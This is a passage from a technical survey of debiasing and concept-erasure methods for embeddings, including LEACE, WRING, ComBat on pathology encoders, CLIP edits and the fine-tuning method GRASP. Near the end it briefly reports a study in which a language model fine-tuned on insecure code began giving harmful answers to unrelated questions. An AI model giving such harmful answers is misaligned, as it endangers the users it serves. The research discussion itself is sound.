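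Language models lose correlated information too. Holstege and colleagues removed occupational gender stereotypes from the last layer of Llama 2 7B and checked whether the model still used factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". Before the edit, a one-unit rise in a word's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. After LEACE the factor was 12.1, and after orthogonal removal of the same covariance it was 5.9. SPLINCE, which protects the factual signal, raised the factor to 24.3, so a model's behavior can change even when the edit protects a covariance.

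### When the goal is robustness rather than privacy

For the hospital that shares embeddings, it is acceptable that a diagnosis hints at a tube, since recipients are allowed to know the diagnosis. TC-LEACE therefore keeps the link between tube and label on purpose. After the edit,

$$\text{Cov}(x,z) = (\rho_1-\rho_0)\,\text{Cov}(x,y),$$

where $y$ is the diagnosis. Someone who wants to stop a classifier from relying on tubes may find this alarming, because the embedding is still correlated with the spurious attribute and an ordinary linear probe for tubes will still find it.

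The correlation that remains is one that any correct diagnosis would have, since a classifier that always gave the right answer would also flag most images with tubes. The tube becomes a shortcut when it makes the scores of two patients with the same diagnosis differ. TC-LEACE removes that dependence, at least for average linear scores. LEACE instead makes a tube count against a pneumothorax. In the table of average scores, an image with a tube scores 0.77 lower than one without, whatever the diagnosis. At the original hospital, this penalty offsets the higher disease rate among patients with tubes. At a hospital that places tubes mostly for other reasons, the penalty would have nothing to offset and would only lower the scores of patients with tubes. If the four kinds of image look the same at both hospitals, the condition that TC-LEACE imposes still holds for the new mix, but the one that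 LEACE imposes doesn't.

That is an argument for conditional erasure, but the X-ray results are weaker evidence for robustness than they look. The test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients, with the same association of 0.77 between tube and diagnosis, so using the tube as a shortcut would have improved a probe's test performance. The unedited probe probably did use it, since its pneumothorax score predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.886 for the true diagnosis. Part of the 0.176 drop under LEACE may come from removing this shortcut, which would be desirable for robustness.

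A better figure for that team is the AUROC for separating untreated pneumothoraces from clear images, because neither group has a tube and the untreated patients are the ones who still need treatment. The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.886 to 0.808 with LEACE and to 0.854 with TC-LEACE. An edit might still help at a fixed decision threshold if the unedited probe gives untreated patients lower scores because they have no tube, but an AUROC computed only on images without tubes can't show that.

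Testing for robustness requires data in which the correlation changes. Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers on short biographies in which being a professor was correlated with gender, and on online comments in which toxicity was correlated with language, then tested them on data without these correlations. As the training correlation grew stronger, SPLINCE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE and orthogonal removal, because those methods deleted more of the task signal. The choice of eraser could affect accuracy because the probes were regularized.

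A simpler option than TC-LEACE also follows from the identity for $\text{Cov}(x,z)$. If an engineer fits ordinary LEACE on a sample in which tubes are equally common among the sick and the healthy, $\rho_1-\rho_0$ is zero and the diagnosis part vanishes. LEACE then deletes an average of the within-class differences and leaves the diagnosis direction alone, unless the two overlap in the encoder's embeddings. Estimating what to remove this way requires images that break the correlation, and these become scarcer as the shortcut gets stronger. CANDID-PTX has 170 X-rays with a tube and no pneumothorax, and the Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land.

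## How removing one bias can strengthen another

Counterexamples are even scarcer when a dataset has two spurious attributes, because the most useful images have to break both correlations at once. Most of the experiments so far involved only one spurious attribute, but Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) argued in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that real images usually contain several. They found that suppressing one shortcut often makes a classifier rely more on another.

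### UrbanCars and its two shortcuts

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study this under controlled conditions. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object pasted beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as pickup trucks and vans. The background is either urban (such as an alley or crosswalk) or rural (such as a forest road), and the second object is also either urban (such as a fire hydrant) or rural (such as a cow).

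In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only the background conflicts in 4.75%, only the object conflicts in another 4.75%, and both conflict in 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000 images. The test set contains all combinations in equal numbers.

The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* shows the effect with a method called Just Train Twice (JTT). JTT trains a model briefly, then trains a second model on data where the examples the first one got wrong appear 100 times as often. The table gives average accuracy, weighted by the training frequencies, and how many points lower accuracy is on each kind of conflicting image.

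| Method | Average accuracy | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| JTT, first model trained for 1 epoch | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −37.6 |
| JTT, first model trained for 2 epochs | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble, frozen encoder | 97.3 | −11.2 | −9.0 | −43.3 |

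With one epoch (one pass through the data), JTT nearly halved the background gap but widened the object gap. With two epochs, it narrowed the object gap but widened the background gap. The gap for images with both conflicts shrank in both cases, so someone who looked only at this worst group would have seen an improvement and missed that another gap had widened.

Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, trains on images with a swapped background or object and has a separate final layer for each kind of change. It nearly closed all three gaps when training could also change the encoder, but left a gap of 43.3 points when the encoder was frozen.

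Both methods also depend on someone choosing what to look for, directly or through a tuning set. Li and colleagues found a shortcut in CLIP that few people would have thought to look for. Many ImageNet photos of cartons have a Chinese watermark. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every ImageNet validation image, CLIP ViT-L/14's zero-shot accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points, while its accuracy over all classes fell by 4.4 points.

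### When one shortcut was compensating for another

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a linear model to work out when removing a shortcut harms a group. Each attribute adds to or subtracts from the score for the correct class, and a positive total means a correct answer. Suppose the car's shape contributes 2. The background contributes 3 if it matches the class and −3 if it conflicts, and the object likewise contributes 2.5 or −2.5.

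| Image | Score before | Score without the background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing conflicts | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Background conflicts | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Object conflicts | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both conflict | −3.5 | −0.5 |

Removing the background makes the classifier wrong on images where only the object conflicts. The weight on the object hasn't changed, but the background no longer compensates for the misleading object. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support. In his model, this loss causes a correctly classified group to be misclassified exactly when the group's score was positive but no larger than the contribution it lost.

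The lowest score in the table rose from −3.5 to −0.5. In general, removing a shortcut can only help images on which every shortcut conflicts with the true label. Alavi proves that removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, and that every group is classified correctly once the true evidence outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together.

With logistic regression and unlimited data, an attribute that matches the class 95% of the time contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to the log-odds. If two such shortcuts both point to the wrong class, the car's shape must contribute more than 5.89 to outweigh them, so it must predict the class by itself more than 99.7% of the time. Removing one shortcut lowers that threshold to 95%.

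Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a stock-photo watermark. He removed a shortcut by randomizing it in the training images while leaving the bird intact. With a ResNet-50, randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the label. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background conflicted. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when he randomized the background, 85.8% when he randomized the watermark, and 98.2% when he randomized both. A CLIP ViT-B/16 showed changes in the predicted directions, both with a linear probe and after fine-tuning.

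These image edits are a best case because they remove a shortcut without changing the evidence for the class. Projecting out a direction often removes some of that evidence too, and it has another side effect in systems that compare embeddings by angle.

### Why projection magnifies the biases it leaves

Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *WRING Out the Bias*, define the bias of an embedding $v$ toward $d_1$ over $d_2$ as the difference between its two cosine similarities. For example, the query "a loyal dog" is biased if it is closer to labradors than to pit bulls. Let $P$ be the matrix that keeps only a vector's component in the subspace to be deleted, so that projection turns $v$ into $v - Pv$. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ have length one, then

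$$\text{bias after} = \frac{(v-Pv)\cdot(d_1-d_2)}{\|v-Pv\|} = \frac{\|v\|}{\|v-Pv\|}\left(\text{bias before} - \frac{Pv\cdot(d_1-d_2)}{\|v\|}\right).$$

If the deleted subspace is orthogonal to $d_1$ and $d_2$, the last term is zero, and projection multiplies the bias by the ratio of the vector's old length to its new length. The vector is now shorter, so whatever remains makes up a larger share of it. If projection removes a share $f$ of the squared length, the factor is $1/\sqrt{1-f}$, which is 1.03 for 5%, 1.12 for 20% and 1.41 for 50%.

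If the subspaces overlap, the last term can raise or lower the bias, through the same offsetting that can increase skew in image search. Gerych and colleagues expect orthogonal subspaces to be common. In three of their four datasets, the directions for different attributes had average cosine similarities below 0.03, and in the fourth the average was 0.23.

Their alternative, Weighted Rotational Debiasing (WRING), restores the lost length without restoring the bias:

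$$v_{\text{WRING}} = v - Pv + \|Pv\|\,w.$$

Here $w$ is a unit vector in the deleted subspace that is equally similar to every group. If the columns of $A$ are the unit-length group embeddings, then $w$ points along $A(A^TA)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying this by $A^T$ gives $\mathbf{1}$, so $w$ has the same dot product with every group embedding.

Suppose an embedding space has four axes, for indoors, outdoors, labrador and pit bull. The query (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) has length one, a background bias of 0.6 and a breed bias of 0.6.

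| Edit | Result | Background bias | Breed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Projection, rescaled | (0, 0, 0.99, 0.14) | 0 | 0.85 |
| WRING | (0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.1) | 0 | 0.6 |

Projection removed half the squared length, so the breed bias grew by a factor of 1.41. WRING left it unchanged.

Gerych and colleagues call WRING a rotation, but its angle depends on the embedding. It can map an indoor query and an outdoor query to the same vector, which no single rotation could do.

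### When the larger bias changes a decision

A larger cosine bias doesn't necessarily change what a system does. In an image search where only the query is edited, for example, the same factor, $\|v\|/\|v-Pv\|$, multiplies the query's similarity to every image, so the order of the results stays the same.

The rescaling factor matters when a system compares scores that have different factors, or compares a score with a fixed number. If an application flags every image with a similarity above 0.25, a factor of 1.41 raises an image from 0.20 to 0.28, so it is flagged. In a zero-shot classifier, projection may shorten one class prompt more than another. For example, if it removes 50% of one prompt's squared length and 10% of the other's, an image might have dot products of 0.20 and 0.24 with the shortened prompts. Rescaling the prompts to length one turns these into 0.28 and 0.25, which changes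 the predicted class. Search results can also change order if the edit is applied to the images and each one is then rescaled by its own length.

Deleting one bias from a query can by itself reorder search results so that another bias has more effect. Suppose a collection has 400 portraits, 100 for each combination of two genders and two racial groups. For some query, gender raises or lowers a portrait's score by 0.3 and race by 0.1. The top 200 results are all of one gender, half from each racial group. If an engineer deletes gender from the query, only race affects the score, and the top 200 are all from one racial group. Race still changes each score by 0.1, but the larger gender effect no longer hides it.

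WRING wouldn't prevent this if all the portraits are equally similar to $w$, because it would add the same amount to every score and return the same results as projection.

### Tests of the rotation

Gerych and colleagues tested WRING with three CLIP encoders on FairFace, CelebA, the Spawrious dog images, and a set of fashion product photos. For each query, such as "ambitious" or "elegant", they compared each group's share of the top results with its share of the dataset and recorded the largest difference. They edited the query to remove one attribute, such as gender, and measured how much the balance of another, such as race, changed. CelebA has no race labels, so they used CLIP's predictions.

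The figures below, in percentage points, are averages of their published results for three of the datasets, taken over encoders, query types and both choices of attribute. Here, each group's direction is the average embedding of its images.

| Dataset | Imbalance in the edited attribute: before | After projection | After WRING | Shift in the other attribute: projection | Shift: WRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
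| FairFace | 8.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| CelebA | 13.9 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Spawrious | 22.6 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

The two methods were about equally good at balancing the edited attribute, but WRING disturbed the other one much less. The shifts are absolute values, so an accidental improvement counts the same as a deterioration. Gerych and colleagues also report signed changes for ViT-L/14, where projection increased the imbalance in the other attribute by 26.7% on average. With directions taken from text, projection changed that imbalance by only −0.6%, but it barely reduced the imbalance it was meant to fix, from 16.7 to 15.0 points.

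If only the query changes, the scale factor can't explain WRING's advantage here, because the results are rankings and rescaling the query doesn't change them. The only other difference between the two edits is the added term $\|Pv\|\,w$. With two groups, $w$ points along the sum of the two group embeddings, which is what the groups have in common. Projecting out both averages removes this shared content, as does projecting out the prompts "man" and "woman". WRING adds the lost length back along $w$.

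Part of WRING's benefit may come from not deleting the shared content. A projection that removes only the difference between the two averages, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for word vectors, would also keep that content. Gerych and colleagues compared WRING with projections that remove the group directions, so it's unclear how much better WRING is than the simpler method of removing only the difference.

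Removing gender from a CelebA hair-color classifier raised worst-group accuracy across genders from 72.8% to 78.9% with projection and 80.6% with WRING. Both methods lowered worst-group accuracy across groups defined by age, skin tone or nose shape, but only by 0.7 to 2.3 points. The drop was slightly smaller with WRING than with projection for age and nose shape, and slightly larger for skin tone.

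Gerych and colleagues conclude that WRING doesn't reduce retrieval accuracy on the fashion photos. Given the wide error bars, most of their results support this, but not all. With the CLIP encoder trained on LAION-2B and image directions for both methods, removing color lowered accuracy for tops from 81.3% to 63.2% with WRING and to 77.1% with projection.

### Edited CLIP embeddings on UrbanCars

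WRING's tests change one attribute and check another. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested edits on UrbanCars, where two shortcuts affect the same task. They edited frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings with methods that get the spurious attributes from a language model, then trained a linear probe on the edited embeddings. All figures are accuracy in percent, and the last three columns give accuracy for the worst group when images are grouped by background, by object or by both.

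| Embeddings | Overall | Worst by background | Worst by object | Worst by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83.87 | 68.55 | 65.32 | 38.71 |
| RoboShot | 72.40 | 48.39 | 51.61 | 8.06 |
| PRISM-mini | 73.79 | 52.40 | 51.60 | 11.29 |
| PRISM | 61.49 | 32.30 | 33.10 | 3.23 |
| PRISM-mini, true attributes | 76.61 | 56.45 | 57.26 | 20.97 |
| PRISM, true attributes | 67.94 | 49.20 | 45.20 | 17.74 |

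Every edit made the probe worse on every measure. The smallest groups have about 62 test images each, so the unedited probe classified 24 images correctly in its worst group, and the probe with PRISM's edit classified two correctly.

A language model could easily identify the background as relevant, but nothing would lead it to name a fire hydrant that researchers pasted in. Mertia and colleagues therefore gave PRISM and PRISM-mini prompts that named both true attributes. Both methods improved but still performed much worse than the unedited probe.

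Their explanation is that the text directions for the two attributes overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, and that removing one leaves part of the other, which the classifier then uses. This could happen if a method removes only one attribute. But PRISM-mini deletes everything in the span of the directions it receives, so if it receives both, nothing along either direction remains, however much they overlap.

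The losses also don't look like one shortcut replacing another. They were largest on images where both shortcuts conflict with the class, and in Alavi's model, removing a shortcut can't hurt those images. The edits probably removed evidence about the cars themselves. The classes and both attributes all contrast urban with rural, so a text direction that separates city streets from farm roads is likely to also separate sedans from pickup trucks. If the text directions also missed part of how CLIP encodes backgrounds and objects in images, the probe would have had less evidence about the car and nearly as much about the shortcuts.

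The same problem shows up without any editing. CLIP's zero-shot classifier scored 50% overall and 0% in the worst group.

### Finding shortcuts from pairs of similar images

Mertia and colleagues propose an edit that doesn't use text. In UrbanCars, the average similarity between images of the same class and background is 0.630. It falls to 0.589 for images of the same class on different backgrounds, and to 0.584 for images of different classes on the same background. The encoder therefore separates car types only slightly more than it separates backgrounds.

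Only 18.1% of the 16 million pairs of training images from different classes share a background type or an object type, but 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs do. Selecting very similar pairs from different classes therefore finds the shortcuts without anyone naming them.

The method then learns a 768 × 768 matrix $W$, starting from the identity. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of images $i$ and $j$ after multiplication by $W$. For each selected pair from different classes, the loss is $\max(0,\, s_{ij} - m_{\text{push}})$, which pushes the two apart until their similarity falls to $m_{\text{push}}$. For a sample of dissimilar pairs from the same class, the loss is $\max(0,\, m_{\text{pull}} - s_{ij})$, which pulls them together. In a single run, worst-group accuracy was 83.87% with both losses, 48.39% with pushing alone and 6.45% with pulling alone.

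Over three runs, a linear probe on the transformed embeddings had a worst-group accuracy of 81.18% and an overall accuracy of 90.59%. The 81.18% figure needs some care because it also appears in two other places in the main results.

- It is also given as the overall accuracy of the unedited probe, which is probably a misprint. The supplement gives 83.87%, which is the figure in the table above, and the paper's stated gap of 45.16 points between overall and worst-group accuracy is correct only with 83.87%. The other results fit a test set of 496 images, and no whole number of correct answers out of 496 gives 81.18%.
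- It is also the worst-group accuracy when CLIP's prompts classify the transformed embeddings, again over three runs. The supplement reports a single run of this version at 66.13%, so the result is less certain.

The linear probe's 81.18% is plausible. It equals 151 correct answers out of 186, the total from three runs on a group of 62 images, and the single run in the supplement reached 83.87%. The improvement over 38.71% is far too large to be noise.

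It is less clear why the probe improves. If $W$ is invertible, Holstege and colleagues' theorem implies that an unregularized probe with a single best solution would make the same predictions with or without $W$. So the gain must come from something else, such as regularization, rescaling the vectors to length one, or the choice among many boundaries that fit the training images equally well. The embeddings already contained enough information about the cars, and $W$ made it easier for the probe to use.

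Changing the encoder helped about as much as the edit. An unedited probe on SigLIP, another image-text model, scored 62.90% in the worst group, and the edit raised this to 87.10%. On DINOv3, which learns from images alone, the unedited probe scored 80.65%, and the edit raised this to 83.87%, a difference of two images.

The method needs a class label for every training image. It also needs counterexamples, because two images from different classes can share a background type only if that background is unusual for one of them. In UrbanCars, 780 of the 8,000 training images are counterexamples for at least one shortcut. Without them, no two images from different classes would share a shortcut, and the method would find nothing.

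On BFFHQ, a set of face photos in which age is correlated with a demographic attribute, probes had lower worst-group accuracy when fewer training images broke the correlation. When 5% did, the pair method's probe reached 95.87%, against 92.80% for PRISM and 92.00% for the unedited probe. When 0.5% did, the figures were 84.00%, 83.20% and 78.00%. With prompts instead of a probe, PRISM scored 87.60% at both levels, because it doesn't learn from the training images, and the pair method scored 88.00% at 0.5%.

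## Whether one edit holds across downstream tasks

Mertia and colleagues learned their matrix from the class labels of one task and tested it on the same task. That test is enough for a team with a single classifier, but a provider that edits a shared encoder needs stronger evidence because it doesn't know what its users will build. It would have to fix the edit in advance, then show that it helps on several tasks where the attribute is a shortcut and does little or no harm on tasks where the attribute is irrelevant. The shortcut also shouldn't return when users train new classifiers on the edited embeddings or fine-tune the encoder on their own data.

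Removing a cue without harming other tasks is hard because a cue that is spurious for one task may be needed for another. Printed text may be irrelevant to recognizing a truck but useful for identifying a shop. The color of a stained tissue slide doesn't indicate whether the tissue is cancerous, but a laboratory that monitors its own staining needs to measure it. Sex and age shouldn't change whether a model finds a collapsed lung, yet a model that estimates osteoporosis risk would do worse without them.

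Deleting the same direction can barely affect one task and ruin performance on another, because the loss in performance depends on the angle between the deleted direction and the direction each task relies on. The loss is largest when a task predicts the deleted attribute itself.

### Hospital signatures in pathology embeddings

Pathologists diagnose cancer from stained slices of tissue, which many hospitals scan into large digital images. A pathology encoder embeds small patches of these images, and developers train classifiers on the embeddings. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and these differences show up in the embeddings. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) reports that linear methods could identify the hospital from the embeddings of every encoder tested. The directions along which the embeddings varied most also separated the hospitals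 well, so deleting those directions would also remove much of the embeddings' variation.

The hospital signature can be read from the embeddings, and it also causes errors. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders and traced mistakes about cancer type to images of other types from the same hospital. They also introduced the robustness index, which measures whether an embedding's neighbors share its biology or its hospital. A tumor patch counts as robust if it is surrounded by tumor patches from other hospitals, but not if it is surrounded by healthy patches from its own.

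Kömen, de Jong and colleagues built a public benchmark, PathoROB, around this index, with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centers, sorted into 28 biological classes. According to BIFOLD, where several of the researchers work, all 20 encoders they tested had robustness deficits, and a classifier could identify a patch's hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the encoders' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877.

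Kömen and colleagues also tried to repair the encoders without retraining them. They normalized the stain colors in the images, corrected the embeddings for differences between hospitals, and combined the two methods. BIFOLD describes the reduction in hospital-driven errors as substantial but incomplete, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that performance still dropped across hospitals even with the combination.

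#### ComBat on four diagnostic tasks

ComBat, a common correction for hospital differences, comes from gene-expression analysis. It estimates how much each hospital shifts and stretches every coordinate of the embedding, then undoes both while trying to keep biological differences. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* called it a promising solution for pathology. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*.

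The study tested six frozen encoders on four two-class tasks with two aggregators, small networks that combine a slide's patch embeddings into one prediction. Each task used slides from only two hospitals. The link between hospital and diagnosis in the training set went from none to perfect in five equal steps, with the number of slides held constant. The test slides had no such link, so a fall in accuracy shows that the model relied on the hospital.

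The score is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against the strength of the link. If balanced accuracy at the five steps is 90%, 88%, 85%, 80% and 60%, the score is 0.25 × (45 + 88 + 85 + 80 + 30) = 82, the same as for a classifier that stays at 82% throughout.

The table summarizes the change in score after ComBat, in points. Each row covers 12 combinations of encoder and aggregator.

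| Task | Combinations that improved | Average change | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign or malignant skin tumor | 2 | −0.9 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Metastasis in lymph nodes (CAMELYON16) | 9 | +1.6 | −2.1 | +7.8 |
| Two types of breast cancer | 1 | −2.3 | −8.5 | +1.0 |
| Two types of lung cancer | 2 | −0.9 | −3.8 | +0.1 |

Overall, ComBat lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations. Someone who had tested only CAMELYON16 would have recommended it.

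The breast cancer losses were concentrated in two encoders, CONCH and KEEP, which lost 4.0 to 8.5 points, while the other four lost 0.8 on average. CONCH and KEEP also had the weakest hospital signatures before the correction and by far the highest scores on this task. ComBat probably removed information about the cancer from their embeddings, which had little hospital signal to correct. If each hospital contributes only one diagnosis to the data used to fit a correction, removing the difference between hospitals also removes the difference between diagnoses. Carretero and colleagues don't specify which slides they used to fit ComBat. Their score also combines accuracy with robustness, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that classifiers relied more on the hospital.

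#### Retraining the encoder against stain and scanner differences

A provider can also fine-tune the encoder itself before distributing it. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports applying one recipe to ten encoders. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and a combined score over three suites of downstream benchmarks rose by 43%, with no observed trade-off. The 43% gain is unlikely to be a simple rise in accuracy, so the combined score is hard to interpret.

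*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), which appears to describe the same or closely related experiments, reports robustness gains of 0.048 to 0.366 for individual encoders. Most of the encoders ended near 0.9, and those that started highest gained least. But on TCGA, one of PathoROB's datasets, with every encoder, an embedding's nearest neighbors became less likely to share its class, though this change was small compared with the gain in robustness.

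This is the strongest evidence for a persistent fix in pathology, because the benchmarks cover many downstream tasks and the same recipe worked on every encoder. It doesn't show that deleting a direction would transfer equally well, since fine-tuning can reorganize the whole embedding.

By contrast, *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) ties its repair to a single task. The method adds a small network $h$ after the encoder. Let $x_m^{s}$ be the embedding of specimen $m$ on scanner $s$, and let $d$ be one minus the cosine similarity. The added loss is

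$$(1-\alpha)\,d\bigl(h(x_m^{s_1}), h(x_m^{s_2})\bigr)^2 + \alpha\,\max\bigl\{0,\; r - d\bigl(h(x_m^{s_1}), h(x_n^{s_1})\bigr)\bigr\}^2.$$

The first term pulls together two scans of one specimen, and the second pushes apart different specimens from one scanner until their distance reaches $r$. With $r = 0.5$, two specimens at distance 0.2 add $0.09\alpha$ to the loss, and two at distance 0.6 add nothing. The loss doesn't use diagnoses, so in principle $h$ could serve many tasks. But the method trains $h$ together with a classifier for EGFR, a gene whose mutations guide lung cancer treatment, so its usefulness on other tasks is untested.

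### Sex, race and age in chest X-ray embeddings

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested one edit on a model that predicts 14 labels at once. They used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from the embeddings of three frozen encoders, BiomedCLIP, DINOv2 and RAD-DINO. They then trained new classifiers on the edited embeddings of 15,000 patients from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The edit removed most of the demographic information that a linear model could recover. It also narrowed the gaps between age groups in underdiagnosis, the rate at which the model labels sick patients as healthy.

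That is a favorable result after retraining, but it doesn't meet the provider's requirements. Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE on all 15,000 patients, including the test patients, and describe it as an analytical tool rather than a deployable fix. They applied the erasure only to CheXpert, although they also had embeddings of a second collection, NIH ChestX-ray14, from two of the same encoders. Applying the CheXpert matrix for sex and age to the NIH embeddings would have tested whether the edit holds at another institution.

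The measurements also give little information about individual diagnoses. Underdiagnosis depends on a single label, "No Finding", and the study's measure of general usefulness is an AUROC averaged over the labels. If an edit lowered the AUROC for one of 14 diagnoses by 0.14 and left the others unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.01.

Erasing the demographic attributes did not change the success of membership inference attacks, a privacy threat in which someone tries to work out from a model's outputs whether a patient was in its training data. The choice of classifier trained on the embeddings mattered much more. On unedited RAD-DINO embeddings, the attack had an AUC of 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a small neural network trained for 30 epochs, though the two classifiers had similar diagnostic performance.

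Task-conditional erasure doesn't extend easily to many diagnoses either, since TC-LEACE protects only the task it conditions on. Chest tubes also drain fluid from around the lungs, so among patients with the same pneumothorax status, those with a tube are more likely to have fluid there. The average difference between images with and without a tube therefore partly reflects the fluid, and TC-LEACE deletes the direction of that difference while protecting the pneumothorax signal. Conditioning on all 14 labels would require $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ groups, more than the number of patients in Askari and Golnari's sample.

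As He and colleagues point out, the regression-based defense in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) requires the protected attributes of every image it edits. This is a practical obstacle because a clinic that wanted to use the defense for race would have to record each patient's race before running a diagnosis.

### CLIP edits on several datasets

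Chuang and colleagues, Adila and colleagues, and Molahasani and colleagues all wrote or generated new prompts for each dataset, so each method's Waterbirds and CelebA results come from different edits. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) has the same limitation. It breaks CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings into 50 concepts, removes those that look spurious, and rebuilds the embeddings from the rest. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds improved by 22.6%. On iWildCam, a set of animal photos from camera traps, zero-shot accuracy rose from 6.23% to 18.8%.

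The spurious concepts were chosen separately for each dataset, so the results are evidence that the method works on several datasets, but not that one edit holds across them. To test that, one could remove the background concepts found on Waterbirds and then run iWildCam with the same matrix. A useful control would be classifying photos by habitat, a task that depends on the deleted concepts.

Dyslexify comes closer, because for each encoder Hufe and colleagues switched off the same set of attention heads on all their test sets. On ordinary images, the ViT-L model lost the most accuracy on the Aircraft dataset, perhaps because printed markings help to identify an aircraft. None of their standard benchmarks requires the model to read, so it is unknown how much the edit would hurt a user who needs it to read text. SANER also uses one trained edit, and its small loss on ImageNet is reassuring,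 but ImageNet has little to do with gender.

Most tests of one deletion on several related attributes use CelebA. LEACE doesn't use the task label, so among the 85 CelebA pairs it gives the same matrix for every task paired with a given erased attribute. *MANCE* measures five other attributes after each deletion. Both test whether an edit leaves other face attributes intact, but neither shows that the edit removes a shortcut on a new kind of image.

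### Fine-tuning after an upstream edit

Even refitting a probe on frozen embeddings can undo much of an edit, as it did for LEACE on the biographies, and fine-tuning gives the model far more freedom to do so.

Suppose an encoder's last layer computes $Mh$, where $h = (h_1, h_2)$, $h_1$ represents the bird, $h_2$ represents the background, and $M$ starts as the identity matrix. The provider deletes the second output, so users receive $(h_1, 0)$. If users fine-tune $M$ and keep the deletion in place, the first output becomes $M_{11}h_1 + M_{12}h_2$. The gradient for $M_{12}$ is proportional to the prediction error times $h_2$, and its average isn't zero if the background helps predict the label. Training can therefore move background information into the first output, which the deletion doesn't affect. If $M_{12}$ reaches 0.3, the classifier receives 30% of the original background signal through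 that output.

Researchers first studied whether upstream repairs survive fine-tuning in language models. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) trained an upstream model with a method that reduces bias, then fine-tuned a downstream model from its encoder without any such method. The experiments covered four tasks and included fine-tuning on the same data distribution, a new domain and a new task. They showed that the mitigation could carry over to the downstream models.

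Later work was less encouraging. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed et al., 2022) found that reducing bias in pretrained language models before fine-tuning them on two classification tasks did little to reduce discriminatory behavior afterwards. Biases in the fine-tuning data better explained the downstream differences. The title of a 2024 paper makes the corresponding claim that *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*.

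The two findings can both be right. The 2020 experiments trained the upstream encoder with mitigation on a labeled task, while Steed and colleagues intervened on general pretrained models, which is closer to what a provider does when it edits a shared encoder. Both studied text classifiers, so their results don't show how a projected CLIP encoder would behave. None of the CLIP studies described here deleted a direction, fine-tuned the encoder, and then measured whether the shortcut returned.

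### Blocking new reliance during fine-tuning

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose keeping the direction, since a pretrained model may use it legitimately. The harm comes from the extra reliance on it that an unbalanced dataset adds. Their method, GRASP, preserves the model's existing component along the direction and prevents fine-tuning from adding to it.

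Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take their main example from Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This didn't happen when the same code came with an educational framing. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues infer that the model had learned the malicious persona common to its training examples, in addition to the coding task.

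GRASP has three steps.

1. Fine-tune in the ordinary way with LoRA, a technique that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a simple matrix $\Delta W$ to add to it.
2. For each $\Delta W$, find its largest singular value and the corresponding unit vectors $u$ and $v$. The strongest effect of the update is to read the input along $v$ and write to the output along $u$.
3. Discard the update and train again from the start, replacing each gradient $g$ with $g - (u^Tgv)\,uv^T$.

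To first order, the third step keeps $u^TWv$ at its pretrained value. Take $u = v = (1, 0)$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad g = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.1\\ 0.2 & 0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

GRASP sets the 0.8 in the gradient to zero, so the 0.5 in $W$ does not change. Deleting $u$ from the layer's output would erase the whole first row of $W$, including anything useful there. But GRASP still lets the 0.2 change, so the model can learn to write along $u$ in response to a different input.

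#### When the strongest direction is the spurious one

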